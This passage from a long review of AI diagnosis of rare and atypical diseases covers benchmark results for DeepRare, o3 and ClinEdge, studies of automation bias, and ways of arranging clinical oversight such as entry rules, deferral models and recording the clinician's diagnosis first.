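| PubCaseFinder | Matches published cases | 22.8% | 32.3% |
| PhenoBrain | Combines a probabilistic disease model with two trained classifiers | 26.8% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Language model alone | 27.1% | 47.2% |
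| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning version | Language model alone | 33.4% | 51.2% |
| DeepRare | DeepSeek-V3 with tools, stored cases and checking | 57.2% | 67.5% |

DeepRare did much better than the others. Among the rest, the reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (also superseded) gave the right disease as its first answer most often. But the top five answers from PhenoBrain, an older program built on disease knowledge, included the right disease slightly more often than Claude's did. For a clinician choosing which tests to order, PhenoBrain was about as useful as any of the early-2025 language models working alone.

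These averages give each collection equal weight, although one has 40 patients and another has 2,283. Counting every patient equally lowers DeepRare's top-1 accuracy to about 44% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's to about 28%. DeepRare's lowest accuracy, 29%, was on records from a Boston hospital. Zhao and colleagues consider hospital records harder than published cases, which tend to be typical and well documented.

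On 163 patients from a Shanghai hospital, DeepRare also did better than five physicians with at least ten years' experience of rare diseases. It ranked the right disease first for 64.4% of patients, while the physicians averaged 54.6%. DeepRare and the physicians worked from the same short list of findings, and the physicians could use search engines. A physician who could examine the patient or ask questions would have had more information.

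#### What the stored cases contribute

The DeepRare researchers tested their system with parts switched off, which is the closest anyone has come to comparing resemblance with other methods on the same patients. The table shows top-1 accuracy, with GPT-4o as the language model in the first four rows and DeepSeek-V3 in the last.

| Patients | Language model alone | With stored cases | With tools and checking | Full system |
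|---|---|---|---|---|
| 624 from case reports (RAMEDIS) | 35.5% | 70.0% | 36.9% | 73.2% |
| 40 from published papers (MME) | 2.5% | 62.5% | 42.5% | 72.5% |
| 370 from published papers (LIRICAL) | 31.1% | 41.4% | 39.5% | 51.6% |
| 88 from a German clinic (HMS) | 47.7% | 47.7% | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| 153 from Shanghai whose disease is absent from the gallery | 26.1% | 30.7% | 30.7% | 37.3% |

On the RAMEDIS patients, stored cases doubled the language model's accuracy, while tools and checking added less than two percentage points. The gallery of stored cases contained patients very similar to those in RAMEDIS, though identical ones had been removed. Stored cases did not help with the German patients, who had few good matches in the gallery.

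The Shanghai row is the most relevant to untrained diseases. An exemplar system working alone would get all 153 of these patients wrong, because its gallery has no cases of their diseases. DeepRare ranked the correct disease first for 57 of them, which is evidence that general medical knowledge can make up for missing cases. But the diseases were absent only from the gallery. The language model had probably read about many of them in training, and the search tools could look them up, so the result doesn't show how DeepRare would do on a disease nobody has described.

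Stored cases helped a little even here, raising the number of correct first answers from 40 to 47. Zhao and colleagues suggest that patients with similar diseases gave the model a rough idea of the diagnosis. The "tools and checking" column also involves some matching by resemblance, since one of the tools is PubCaseFinder.

#### How DeepRare goes wrong

Three specialists reviewed 200 patients for whom the right disease was missing from DeepRare's first five suggestions. In 41% of these cases the reasoning was orderly, but the program weighted the findings wrongly. For example, it sometimes gave too much weight to antinuclear antibodies, which occur in many conditions, and too little to a very low level of the enzyme alkaline phosphatase, which was far more specific. In another 38.5% it chose a disease that looks almost the same as the right one. It often confused CTCF-related disorder with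 Cornelia de Lange syndrome, which could not be distinguished by the listed findings alone. Factual errors accounted for only 2.5%.

Only further information can separate such look-alikes, as with the earlier patient at (0.5, 0.2). For the 168 Shanghai patients with gene sequences, adding the genetic data raised DeepRare's top-1 accuracy from 39.9% to 69.1%. Exomiser alone reached 55.9%.

The study's abstract also reports 95.4% agreement between experts and the system's reasoning. For this figure, ten physicians checked the references that DeepRare cited for 180 patients and accepted those that were reliable and relevant to its diagnosis. This is a useful check against invented sources, but it doesn't show that the reasoning was sound. Since DeepRare's first answer is so often wrong, the physicians probably accepted many references that supported a wrong diagnosis. BMJ's commentary on the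 study, *Reasoning Based AI in Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026), calls it a conceptual advance whose benefit to patients is still unproven.

### Eighteen diagnoses in 376 unsolved cases

DeepRare's tests all used patients whose diagnosis was already known. A study in the journal *NEJM AI* looked at patients whom specialists had failed to diagnose. Researchers from OpenAI, Boston Children's Hospital and Harvard gave the reasoning model o3 Deep Research the records of 376 such patients, according to OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026). Each record contained the patient's findings and a filtered table of genetic variants, usually with data from both parents.

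These cases are difficult because someone has to judge which variants, if any, could cause the patient's symptoms. A typical sequencing report can contain hundreds of candidates, according to the review *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*. The researchers asked o3 for the most plausible genetic explanation and the evidence for it. At least two people reviewed each candidate, and a diagnosis counted only after a certified laboratory had confirmed the variant. ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026) reports that the model took six to ten minutes per case.

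Doctors reached 18 diagnoses this way, or 4.8% of the cases. They diagnosed 10 of 100 children with disorders of brain development, 4 of 61 patients with neuromuscular disease, 2 of 15 with early psychosis and 2 of 200 cases of sudden unexpected death. The share is modest, but several teams had already examined many of these patients. One woman, Kyra, got her diagnosis just before she turned 28, almost twenty years after her muscles began to weaken.

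In seven of the 18 cases, someone elsewhere had already made the diagnosis, but it was missing from the records the team was using. In several cases, public databases already listed the variant as harmful. Much of the model's contribution was to connect facts that nobody had put together, or that had become available since the last review. This helps the patient, whether or not it counts as reasoning.

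Other cases look more like inference. In one, o3 proposed that a child was missing a piece of chromosome 22, although the deletion was not in the table. It connected a run of poor-quality readings on that chromosome with the child's heart, immune, developmental and psychiatric problems, and sequencing confirmed the deletion. However, this deletion causes DiGeorge syndrome, a well-known condition with recognisable features, so o3 may have recognised the syndrome rather than inferred the deletion. In another case, the model proposed two genes that together explained the patient's muscle and developmental problems, even though the researchers had asked for a single cause. Ada DX did worst on patients with two disorders. Two further patients had damaging variants that didn't quite match the best-known disorder for the gene, so the disorder may be more varied than doctors had thought.

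The researchers didn't measure how much work the wrong suggestions caused. If o3 proposed an explanation for every patient, as they asked, 358 of its explanations have not yet led to a diagnosis. The model's confidence scores helped sort its answers. For patients with known diagnoses, the scores averaged 85.6 for consistently correct answers and 42.1 for the others. But the researchers refined their instructions to the model using those same patients, and the reviewers of the unsolved cases could see the scores.

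The study also had no comparison group. A team of geneticists with the same records and up-to-date databases, or an older program such as Exomiser, might have found some of the same diagnoses. OpenAI helped support the study, and its foundation is funding the next stage. The company has since released newer models, which it says would need their own evaluation.

### The open-ended start of a case

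The patients in the o3 study came with years of test results, but a patient at a first appointment has only a few symptoms, and the doctor must make a differential diagnosis, a list of possible diseases to test for. Arya Rao and colleagues published a study of this stage in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, they gave 21 language models 29 published cases in steps, starting with the patient's age, sex and symptoms, then adding the examination findings and laboratory results. With all the information, every model named the right disease more than 90% of the time. But every model failed more than 80% of the time to give an appropriate differential diagnosis.

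The meaning of the second figure depends on what counts as a failure. Medical students graded the answers, but Mass General Brigham's account does not define a failing list. If a list had to match the expected one exactly, a model that named four of five expected diseases would fail, even though its list would be useful to a doctor.

The study's overall scores suggest that the rule for counting failures was strict. The overall score combines the differential diagnosis with choosing tests, naming the final disease and managing treatment, and it includes a penalty for uneven performance across these tasks. A model that scored 20% on the differential diagnosis and 100% on the other three tasks would average 80% before any penalty. Yet GPT-5 and Grok 4, the best models, scored 78%. The overall score therefore probably gives partial credit for incomplete lists of possible diagnoses, which the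 failure rate counts as failures. If so, the result shows that the lists were nearly always incomplete or flawed, but it is weaker evidence of how often they would have misled a doctor.

Ada DX also did far better at the end of a case than at the start, so the pattern isn't limited to language models. Some of the gap is unavoidable, because a few early symptoms may fit dozens of diseases. Newer models have replaced those that Rao and colleagues tested, which included GPT-5 and Grok 4. Within the study, the more recent models generally did better. The published figures don't separate typical from atypical patients.

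### Cases chosen to defeat pattern matching

*ClinEdge* is the most direct attempt to test language models on patients who don't fit a familiar pattern. An orthopaedic surgeon selected 32 real cases, nearly all with X-rays or other images. Each contained something he and his colleagues expected would make pattern matching fail, such as a second fracture that is easy to miss or a history that contradicts the image. Sharma and colleagues gave the cases to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Fable 5, Microsoft Copilot, DeepSeek Vision, Sarvam 105B and Perplexity Sonar 2.0. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models than those tested.

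The seven systems each answered 32 cases, and 47 of the 224 answers passed (21%). The best systems passed 8 cases and the worst passed 5, a difference well within what chance could produce. All seven failed 11 of the cases, often in the same way. On one hip X-ray, they all missed the same second fracture. None of the failing answers included an expression of doubt, a request for a better image or a refusal to answer.

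Two cases tested how the systems used a patient's history. One paired an image with a false history. All seven systems chose the right option, but three still failed the case because they had misread the image. The other case had no image and described an alarming but harmless problem, and the text included the explanation. Six of the seven systems recommended tests for serious disease.

A surgeon looked for cases that models would fail, so a high failure rate is expected, and Sharma and colleagues warn against reading it as an everyday error rate. The study included no typical cases for comparison, so it can't show that the unusual feature caused the failures. These systems might also do badly on ordinary X-rays. No doctors took the test, and they might also fail some of the cases.

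On nine of the eleven multiple-choice cases, most systems chose the same wrong answer. Sharma and colleagues conclude that asking a second company's model does not provide a real second opinion. That may be right, but several of the wrong options were answers that systems had given when asked without options, so these systems were likely to choose them. Across all 32 cases, pairs of systems both passed or both failed 74.4% of the time, only slightly more than the 66.8% expected if their failures had been independent.

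Many of the failures also have more to do with what the system sees than with how it reasons. A system that misses a fracture will plan the wrong treatment even if it reasons well. *ClinEdge* is therefore weak evidence about whether a language model can reach an unusual diagnosis from findings that someone else has described correctly, the task in the DeepRare study.

Changing the form of the question also changed the results. Six of the situations appeared twice, once with options and once without. In 16 of 42 comparisons, a system passed one version and failed the other. Each system answered each case only once, so some of these differences may be random. The surgeon noted that the same system sometimes gave a different answer on another day.

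The researchers have an interest in the benchmark's reputation, since they may sell evaluations on it to AI developers. They published four of the cases and kept 28 private, which stops developers from training on the answers but also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair. The surgeon who wrote the cases graded the answers first, and a panel of 19 physicians reviewed his grades.

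### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares a resemblance classifier, a causal disease model and a language model on the same atypical patients. The DeepRare study comes closest, because it gave PubCaseFinder, PhenoBrain and several language models the same lists of findings. But PhenoBrain mixes a disease model with trained classifiers, and the study grouped patients by source and disease without measuring how typical they were.

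In a fair test, physicians would grade each patient's atypicality before any system gave an answer, as in the 2024 study. The test would need hundreds of patients, with typical and atypical cases of the same diseases. Every system would receive the same findings, because a program given the full notes has an advantage over one given only a photograph of the face. Some of the diseases would be missing from the gallery and from the disease model, and a few would be too new to appear in the language model's training data. The researchers would have to count refusals and needless follow-up tests as well as correct answers. Without such a test, an advantage for one kind of system may only reflect which patients the researchers chose and how much information they gave the program.

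## Whether clinicians catch the errors

A program can measure resemblance better, leave unfamiliar patients unclassified or reason from causes, but in each case a clinician makes the final decision. A geneticist reads the ranked list from an exemplar system, a dermatologist sees the patients a program leaves unclassified, and a physician judges whether a causal explanation makes sense. Clinician review protects patients only if the clinician notices when the program is wrong.

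Clinicians can miss an error in two ways. Some would have made the right diagnosis alone but follow the program's wrong suggestion, which is called automation bias. Others would have made the same mistake as the program, so its answer gives them no reason for doubt. A better display might help the first group, but the second needs information that neither the clinician nor the program is using.

### Similar cases and average accuracy

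*Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) tested a true prototype system. It sorts brain recordings (EEGs) from intensive-care patients into six types, including seizures, by comparing each one with 45 learned prototypes. Every prototype corresponds to a real recording, so the program can display it. Eight people with medical backgrounds, none of them EEG experts, classified 100 recordings twice, once on their own and once with a comparable prototype and a bar chart of the program's probabilities. With this help, their average accuracy rose from 47% to 71%, and all eight improved.

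This is a large gain, but the bar chart alone might have produced much of it. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, 41 clinicians classified skin lesions with and without the probabilities from an ordinary network called PanDerm. Their accuracy rose from 69% to 80% with the probabilities, even though they saw no similar cases. PanDerm alone scored 81%, so the clinicians who used it did no better overall than the program. However, *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a review, cites a 2020 study by Tschandl and colleagues in which clinicians with AI support were more accurate than either clinicians or the AI alone.

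The biggest improvement came from a commercial exemplar system for lung scans. The reader outlines an abnormal area, and the program retrieves similar areas from a gallery covering 79 diseases. In *Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System* (2021), Pogarell, Bayerl and colleagues tested it with three medical students and three radiology residents. The students' average accuracy rose from 30% to 85%, and the residents' from 61% to 93%. Readers could name up to three diseases, and an answer counted as correct if any of them was right.

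The program also included a textbook and filters for features such as smoking, so the similar images may not account for the whole effect. Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT*, found a much smaller effect with software of the same name from the same company. Two residents could consult other sources whether or not they used the program. On the same 14 patients each, they made 10 correct diagnoses out of 28 without it and 13 with it, and one resident accounted for the whole improvement. The abstract reports a larger rise, from 35.7% to 53.6%, but the 53.6% comes from different patients. With so few readings, even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

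Only one of these experiments on clinicians separates the effect of prototypes from that of the network's answer. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) adapted ProtoPNet, the part-prototype network, to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. Ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, judged 65 images first unaided, then with the network's estimate, then with both the estimate and the matching image parts.

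The ten clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the network's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw the prototypes. The second drop was small enough to be chance, and practice could also explain it because the prototypes always came last. Four of the ten did worse with the prototypes than with the estimate alone. One of them said that, because of the explanations, they lost all interest in the network's answers and stopped looking at them.

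The task was estimation, not diagnosis, and sonographers normally take measurements instead of judging age by eye. Even so, the result suggests that clinicians benefit mainly from the program's answer and much less from seeing the prototypes.

### How often wrong advice misleads

A program can improve accuracy on average and still harm the patients it misdiagnoses. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that, among people reading X-rays, correct advice raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and incorrect advice lowered it by 4.8 points. Among students, incorrect advice lowered accuracy by 9.6 points.

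If correct advice raises clinicians' accuracy by 13.4 points and wrong advice lowers it by 4.8, advice improves average accuracy as long as the program is right for more than about 26% of patients. Most diagnostic programs can reach that rate. But a closed-set classifier is always wrong about patients whose disease is missing from its list, so its advice can only harm their diagnosis, even if it improves average accuracy.

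In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues reported a far larger effect. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image is. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with right advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
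|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong category more than half the time when the advice was wrong. But the table does not show how they would have rated those 12 mammograms without advice, and some may have been harder than the others. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, points out that the AI was simulated and that its first ten suggestions were meant to establish its credibility. Radiologists might trust a hospital's program less, or might come to trust it more over years of use.

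Wrong AI advice may affect where radiologists look as well as what they decide. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to flag a cancer. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This would be a particular problem with unusual cancers, which probably need a longer look.

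Other experiments found smaller effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, found automation bias in its purest form about 7% of the time. Time pressure did not make it more frequent but seemed to make its effects worse. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without false alarms from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave 19 such ratings both times.

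Clinicians can also be more sceptical of a machine than of a colleague. In many breast-screening programmes, two people read every mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested what happened when an AI did the first reading. When the first reading was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if that reading came from the AI as if it came from a person. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% compared with 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms than the human first readers.

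*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice given to clinicians, but some of it was labelled as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice made clinicians less accurate whether or not it was labelled as AI. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a tendency to follow any confident suggestion.

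The rate at which clinicians miss a program's mistakes probably varies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the outcome.

### Whether explanations help clinicians reject it

Showing the program's reasons is meant to help clinicians recognise a bad answer. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes a 2023 experiment in which Jabbour and colleagues tested whether it does, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases, and were right about 73% of the time without AI. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with a heat map of the parts of the chest X-ray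 that influenced its answer.

The researchers also trained some models to be biased. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density. The biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them, according to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), so showing clinicians the irrelevant reasons reduced the loss by only 2.2 points.

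A clinician can compare a patient's image with a similar case, whereas a heat map shows only where the evidence lies. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) tested whether this comparison helps. An ordinary network suggested a diagnosis for each chest X-ray, and one version of the display added four confirmed examples of the suggested disease. If the network suggested fluid around the lung, for instance, the physician could check whether the patient's X-ray resembled four known cases. The researchers chose the images so that the network was wrong on a third of them.

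| What the 69 physicians saw | Correct when the network was right | Correct when the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray only | 45% | 24% |
| Suggested diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| Suggestion and heat map | 65% | 25% |
| Suggestion and four examples | 69% | 27% |

The examples may have helped physicians accept correct advice, although the difference between 64% and 69% is well within the margin of error. They made no difference when the advice was wrong. However, each physician saw only three X-rays with examples, and the network was wrong about only eight images in the whole study, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected. The program also chose examples that represented the suggested disease, whereas an exemplar system would choose ones that resembled the patient.

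Nicolson and colleagues measured the same ability with a true part-prototype network. They counted reliance as appropriate if the clinician moved towards the network's estimate when it was closer to the truth than the clinician's first estimate, and did not move towards it otherwise. For example, if the true age is 200 days, a clinician who changes their estimate from 196 to 190 after the network gives 185 has over-relied on it. Reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images when clinicians saw only the network's estimate and 69.2% when they also saw the prototypes, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians still became slightly more confident when they saw the prototypes.

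Experiments outside medicine suggest why showing similar cases may not help. In *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), nearly 1,000 people without specialist knowledge judged explanations from four kinds of image classifier, including ProtoPNet. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong answers convincing. When they compared the explanations for four possible answers, they picked the correct answer about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

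*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people could identify wrong answers better from examples than from highlighted features, but that good examples could also make them overconfident in a wrong suggestion. Both effects make sense for diagnosis. A clinician can reject a match that looks wrong. But for the earlier patient at (0.5, 0.2), whose disease was not in the training data and looks just like disease A, an exemplar system would display real cases of A that closely resemble the patient, and this resemblance would make the wrong diagnosis more convincing.

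Written explanations may be even riskier, which matters for language models that give reasons for their diagnoses. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a large study that included clinical experts, found that written explanations led to severe over-reliance, although they could help when combined with visual ones.

Some clinical evidence favours explanations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, cites an experiment that deliberately mixed correct and incorrect recommendations. Clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, another review, found that explanations often reduced trust in error-prone systems, and that clinicians often could not reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

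### When the clinician would have been wrong anyway

In the first row of the chest X-ray table, physicians working without advice correctly diagnosed 45% of the images that the network got right, but only 24% of those it got wrong. Solomon and colleagues suggest that the network erred on harder images. They also conclude that physicians trusted its predictions too much, but the physicians did no better on the harder images when they worked alone.

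A trial in lung pathology gives stronger evidence of shared errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) compared 5,264 diagnoses that pathologists made using an ordinary network to their unaided diagnoses of the same cases. The network helped overall, with 477 diagnoses changing from wrong to right and 32 from right to wrong.

The network's displayed answer was wrong for 120 of these diagnoses, and in 93 of them the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong answer. Counting all 93 as automation bias would overstate it, because in 81 of them the pathologist had also been wrong without help. Only the other 12 diagnoses went from right to wrong.

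Pathologists working alone were right about 83% of the time overall. If their errors had been unrelated to the network's, they would have been right on about 99 of those 120, but they were right on at most 39. Several pathologists presumably read each case, so a few difficult slides may account for much of the gap. The result is still poor for anyone who expects a pathologist to be an independent check.

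These results also help explain why experiments disagree so much about automation bias. When researchers invent wrong advice, they can attach it to a case that most clinicians would get right, so the advice can turn many correct diagnoses into wrong ones. A real program tends to make mistakes on harder cases, which fewer clinicians would have diagnosed correctly without it. Invented advice is a good test of whether clinicians defer to a machine, but it may exaggerate how many extra errors a real program causes. It also misses the errors that the clinician and the program share.

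A program and a clinician may make the same errors because both have learned mostly from typical cases. The experiments on skin disease found that doctors diagnose partly by recalling earlier patients, so a patient who resembles earlier patients with a different disease can mislead both the doctor and the program. The program's training labels also come from clinicians. Barnett and colleagues, for example, took the majority vote of EEG readers as the correct answer. If most readers misclassify an unusual recording, the program can learn their mistake, and a test that uses the same kind of vote will count that mistake as correct.

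Suppose m is the program's chance of misdiagnosing a particular patient and c is the clinician's. If their mistakes on any one patient are independent, the share of all patients whom both misdiagnose is

average(m) × average(c) + cov(m, c)

The last term, the covariance, is positive when the patients who are difficult for one are also difficult for the other.

For example, suppose there are 900 typical patients and 100 atypical ones, and the program and the clinician each misdiagnose 5% of the typical patients and half of the atypical ones, or 95 patients each. If every patient were equally hard to diagnose, both would be wrong about the same patient in only about 9 of the 1,000 cases. Because atypical patients are harder for both, this happens in about 27 cases, 25 of which involve atypical patients.

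The overlap grows further if the same resemblance misleads both the clinician and the program. Suppose the clinician misdiagnoses 40 of the 50 atypical patients whom the program gets wrong. Both are then wrong about 42 patients in all. Even a clinician who never defers to the program would miss nearly half of its 95 errors, compared with about a tenth if their errors were unrelated. Agreement on the wrong disease may also make the clinician less likely to order another test.

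### What is known about atypical patients

None of these experiments measured whether similar cases help clinicians with atypical patients, either on average or when the advice is wrong. Barnett and colleagues chose recordings on which experts largely agreed, although across the whole collection any two experts agreed only 52% of the time. Their program has 15 prototypes for recordings that fall between two types. These might be useful for unusual patients, but the choice of recordings left little opportunity to test this.

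Pogarell and colleagues included very rare diseases, such as Kartagener syndrome, and 14 of the 24 diseases in their test had only one patient each. But they selected representative scans, and every disease was in the gallery. Their results suggest that similar cases can help with typical patients who have rare diseases. The results don't show what happens when the patient is atypical or the disease is missing from the gallery. The researchers also didn't report separately on readings where the retrieved cases pointed to the wrong disease.

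Böttcher and colleagues tested only four common disease patterns and some normal scans. Their software always returns diseased matches, even when a reader outlines healthy lung. Solomon and colleagues included both easy and hard images, but an image can be hard because it is faint or cluttered rather than because the patient is unusual. *Man, Machine, or Both?*, a commentary on skin-cancer studies, makes the related criticism that reader studies use lesions someone has already selected, cropped and confirmed, while the diagnosis a doctor most needs to catch may look nothing like the training data.

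*Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* tested a system in which ophthalmologists review only the images that the AI flags, so no clinician could catch the cases it missed. Several of the missed images labelled as age-related macular degeneration had atypical or overlapping features, such as extensive scarring or damage related to severe short-sightedness. Making the AI flag images more readily gave the ophthalmologists many more to review but recovered few of the missed cases of this disease.

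Clinicians' record with unusual patients gives little reason to expect them to catch most of these errors. In the 2019 contest, expert dermatologists recognised only 26% of the skin diseases that were absent from the training data, even with no wrong suggestion to mislead them. However, they had only a photograph. A clinician who can examine the patient, take a history or order a biopsy has evidence that the program lacks.

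The mammography and aneurysm studies found that experience offers some protection against wrong advice. But that protection may depend on having seen many similar cases. If so, a specialist with an atypical patient may be nearly as easy to mislead as the inexperienced readers were. Testing this would require giving experienced clinicians wrong advice about atypical patients.

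## How clinical oversight should be arranged

A clinician who only reads the program's answer will miss many of its errors, especially those the clinician would also have made. Oversight therefore has to begin before the program answers and continue after the patient goes home. The arrangements below follow the order of a patient's care. Most are based on evidence about how these systems fail, because few researchers have tested the arrangements themselves on atypical patients.

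### Who may be entered

The simplest safeguard is a rule about which patients the program may assess. Utah's pilot of AI acne prescriptions has such a rule. In the pilot, which began on October 5, 2026, an app from the company Nolla Health scans the patient's face, scores the acne and can issue a prescription that no clinician has written. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the app chooses among eight creams and other topical drugs. The app is not known to be a prototype or exemplar system, so the pilot is an example of oversight, not evidence about diagnosis by resemblance.

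Under the rules in the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the app must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne, organ impairment or a known reason to avoid the drugs. An identity check can establish a patient's age, but the severity score comes from the software, so a severe case that the software scores as mild gets through.

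Entry rules have to use facts that staff can check, such as an age outside the range of the training cases, an unusual part of the body, a second known disorder or a treatment that has already failed. They cannot exclude a disease missing from the training data by name, because nobody knows yet that the patient has it. These rules disadvantage the people they exclude. Acne is most common in teenagers, but Utah's pilot of AI acne prescribing leaves out nearly all of them. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, hopes to lower the age limit to 13, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

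### Checking the picture before the patient

The program should check image quality first, because staff can retake a blurred photograph but can't change an unusual face. It should then check which camera or scanner took the image. Image files often record this, so the program can refuse images from any device model it hasn't been tested on.

In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) trained several ordinary networks to detect glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, using about 70,000 photographs of the back of the eye. None classified photographs from an unfamiliar camera acceptably. Checking each photograph against a list of approved cameras would have excluded all of these without an unfamiliarity score. But a clinic with a different camera has to wait until someone tests the program with that camera.

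An unfamiliarity score is useful only after the photograph has passed a quality check. Even then, relying on the score can lead to needless referrals and missed cases that look like familiar ones. The system should tell staff which check failed, since "retake the photograph" and "this patient is unlike our cases" call for different responses.

### Training a model to choose who sees a clinician

Instead of setting a threshold on unfamiliarity, developers can train a second model to decide which patients go to a clinician. This is called learned deferral. Ideally, the second model refers patient x when

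P(program wrong | x) > P(clinician wrong | x) + c

where c is the cost of the clinician's time, measured on the same scale as an error. Suppose the program has a 20% chance of being wrong about a patient, the clinician has a 12% chance, and c is 0.05. The right-hand side is 0.17, so the patient goes to the clinician. If the clinician's chance of error were 18%, the program would keep the patient, because the clinician would hardly do better. An ordinary refusal threshold takes no account of this.

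Learning the rule requires cases that both the program and clinicians have diagnosed. Such data are scarce, and most researchers simulate the clinicians. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays, made with and without help from an ordinary AI system. For each of 14 possible findings, the model could accept the AI's answer, ask a radiologist, or ask a radiologist who had also seen the AI's answer. The researchers pooled the readings of up to ten radiologists into one.

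| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists who see the AI's answer | 92.3% |
| Learned deferral, AI or unaided radiologist | 92.0% |
| Learned deferral with all three choices | 97.5% |

The three-choice version sent 38.2% of the decisions to radiologists, with a large gain in accuracy. This may not reduce radiologists' work by 62%, because each decision concerned only one of 14 findings in one X-ray. A radiologist might still have to open almost every image to look for a few of the findings.

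The model also reached 97.5% when its only input was the name of the finding. With only that input, it makes the same choice for every patient for a given finding, perhaps always leaving one finding to the AI and sending another to a radiologist. Adding information from the image did not improve the best model. These results support dividing the work by type of finding, but they don't show that learned deferral can identify atypical patients.

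There is reason to expect a deferral model to do poorly on such patients. It learns from cases in which someone has recorded who was right, and no such cases exist for a disease missing from the training data. Its estimate of the program's error is therefore a guess, extrapolated far beyond its training data, like the prototype rule's near-certainty about the patient at (1, 10).

Wundram and Baumgartner compared two learned-deferral methods with five that refer images when an ordinary network is uncertain. As a good method refers more images, accuracy on the remaining ones should rise. With learned deferral, accuracy rose at first but began to fall once one method referred about 15% of images and the other about 40%. One method had learned a shortcut and mostly referred images of glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. When the researchers added visual noise to the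 images, this method consistently referred images it would have classified correctly and kept those it got wrong.

Most of the uncertainty methods performed better, although one also got worse as it referred more images. The study covers only one disease and two learned-deferral methods, and it tested noise rather than a new disease. It still suggests that learned deferral should follow the checks on equipment and familiarity, not replace them. The same applies to CoDoC, an earlier system from Google researchers, which learns a range of confidence scores within which a clinician should take over. A confident wrong answer would probably fall outside that range.

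### Recording the clinician's diagnosis first

Once a patient has passed these checks, the clinician should record a diagnosis before seeing the program's. The program then can't influence the clinician's first diagnosis, and the hospital has a record of every disagreement. If the final diagnosis proves wrong, the hospital can also check whether the clinician had already made the error or adopted it from the program.

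In the earlier invented clinic, the program and the clinician each misdiagnose 95 of 1,000 patients, and both are wrong about the same 42. Each is therefore wrong alone in 53 cases, so comparing their diagnoses would single out 106 patients for a further test. The comparison would miss the other 42 if both name the same wrong disease. Forty of those 42 are atypical, so a patient with a high unfamiliarity score should get the further test even when the clinician and the program agree.

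*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* gives some idea of how much reading time extra reviews take. In one arrangement, an AI flagged 1,345 women (12.4%) for an extra review on top of the usual human reading. Senior readers recalled 55 of them and found 11 more cancers, or one for about every 122 reviews. Most reviews took no longer than a routine reading, which averages 59 seconds, so each extra cancer took roughly two hours of reading. The readers dismissed over half of the flags after looking at the woman's earlier mammograms, which the AI had not used.

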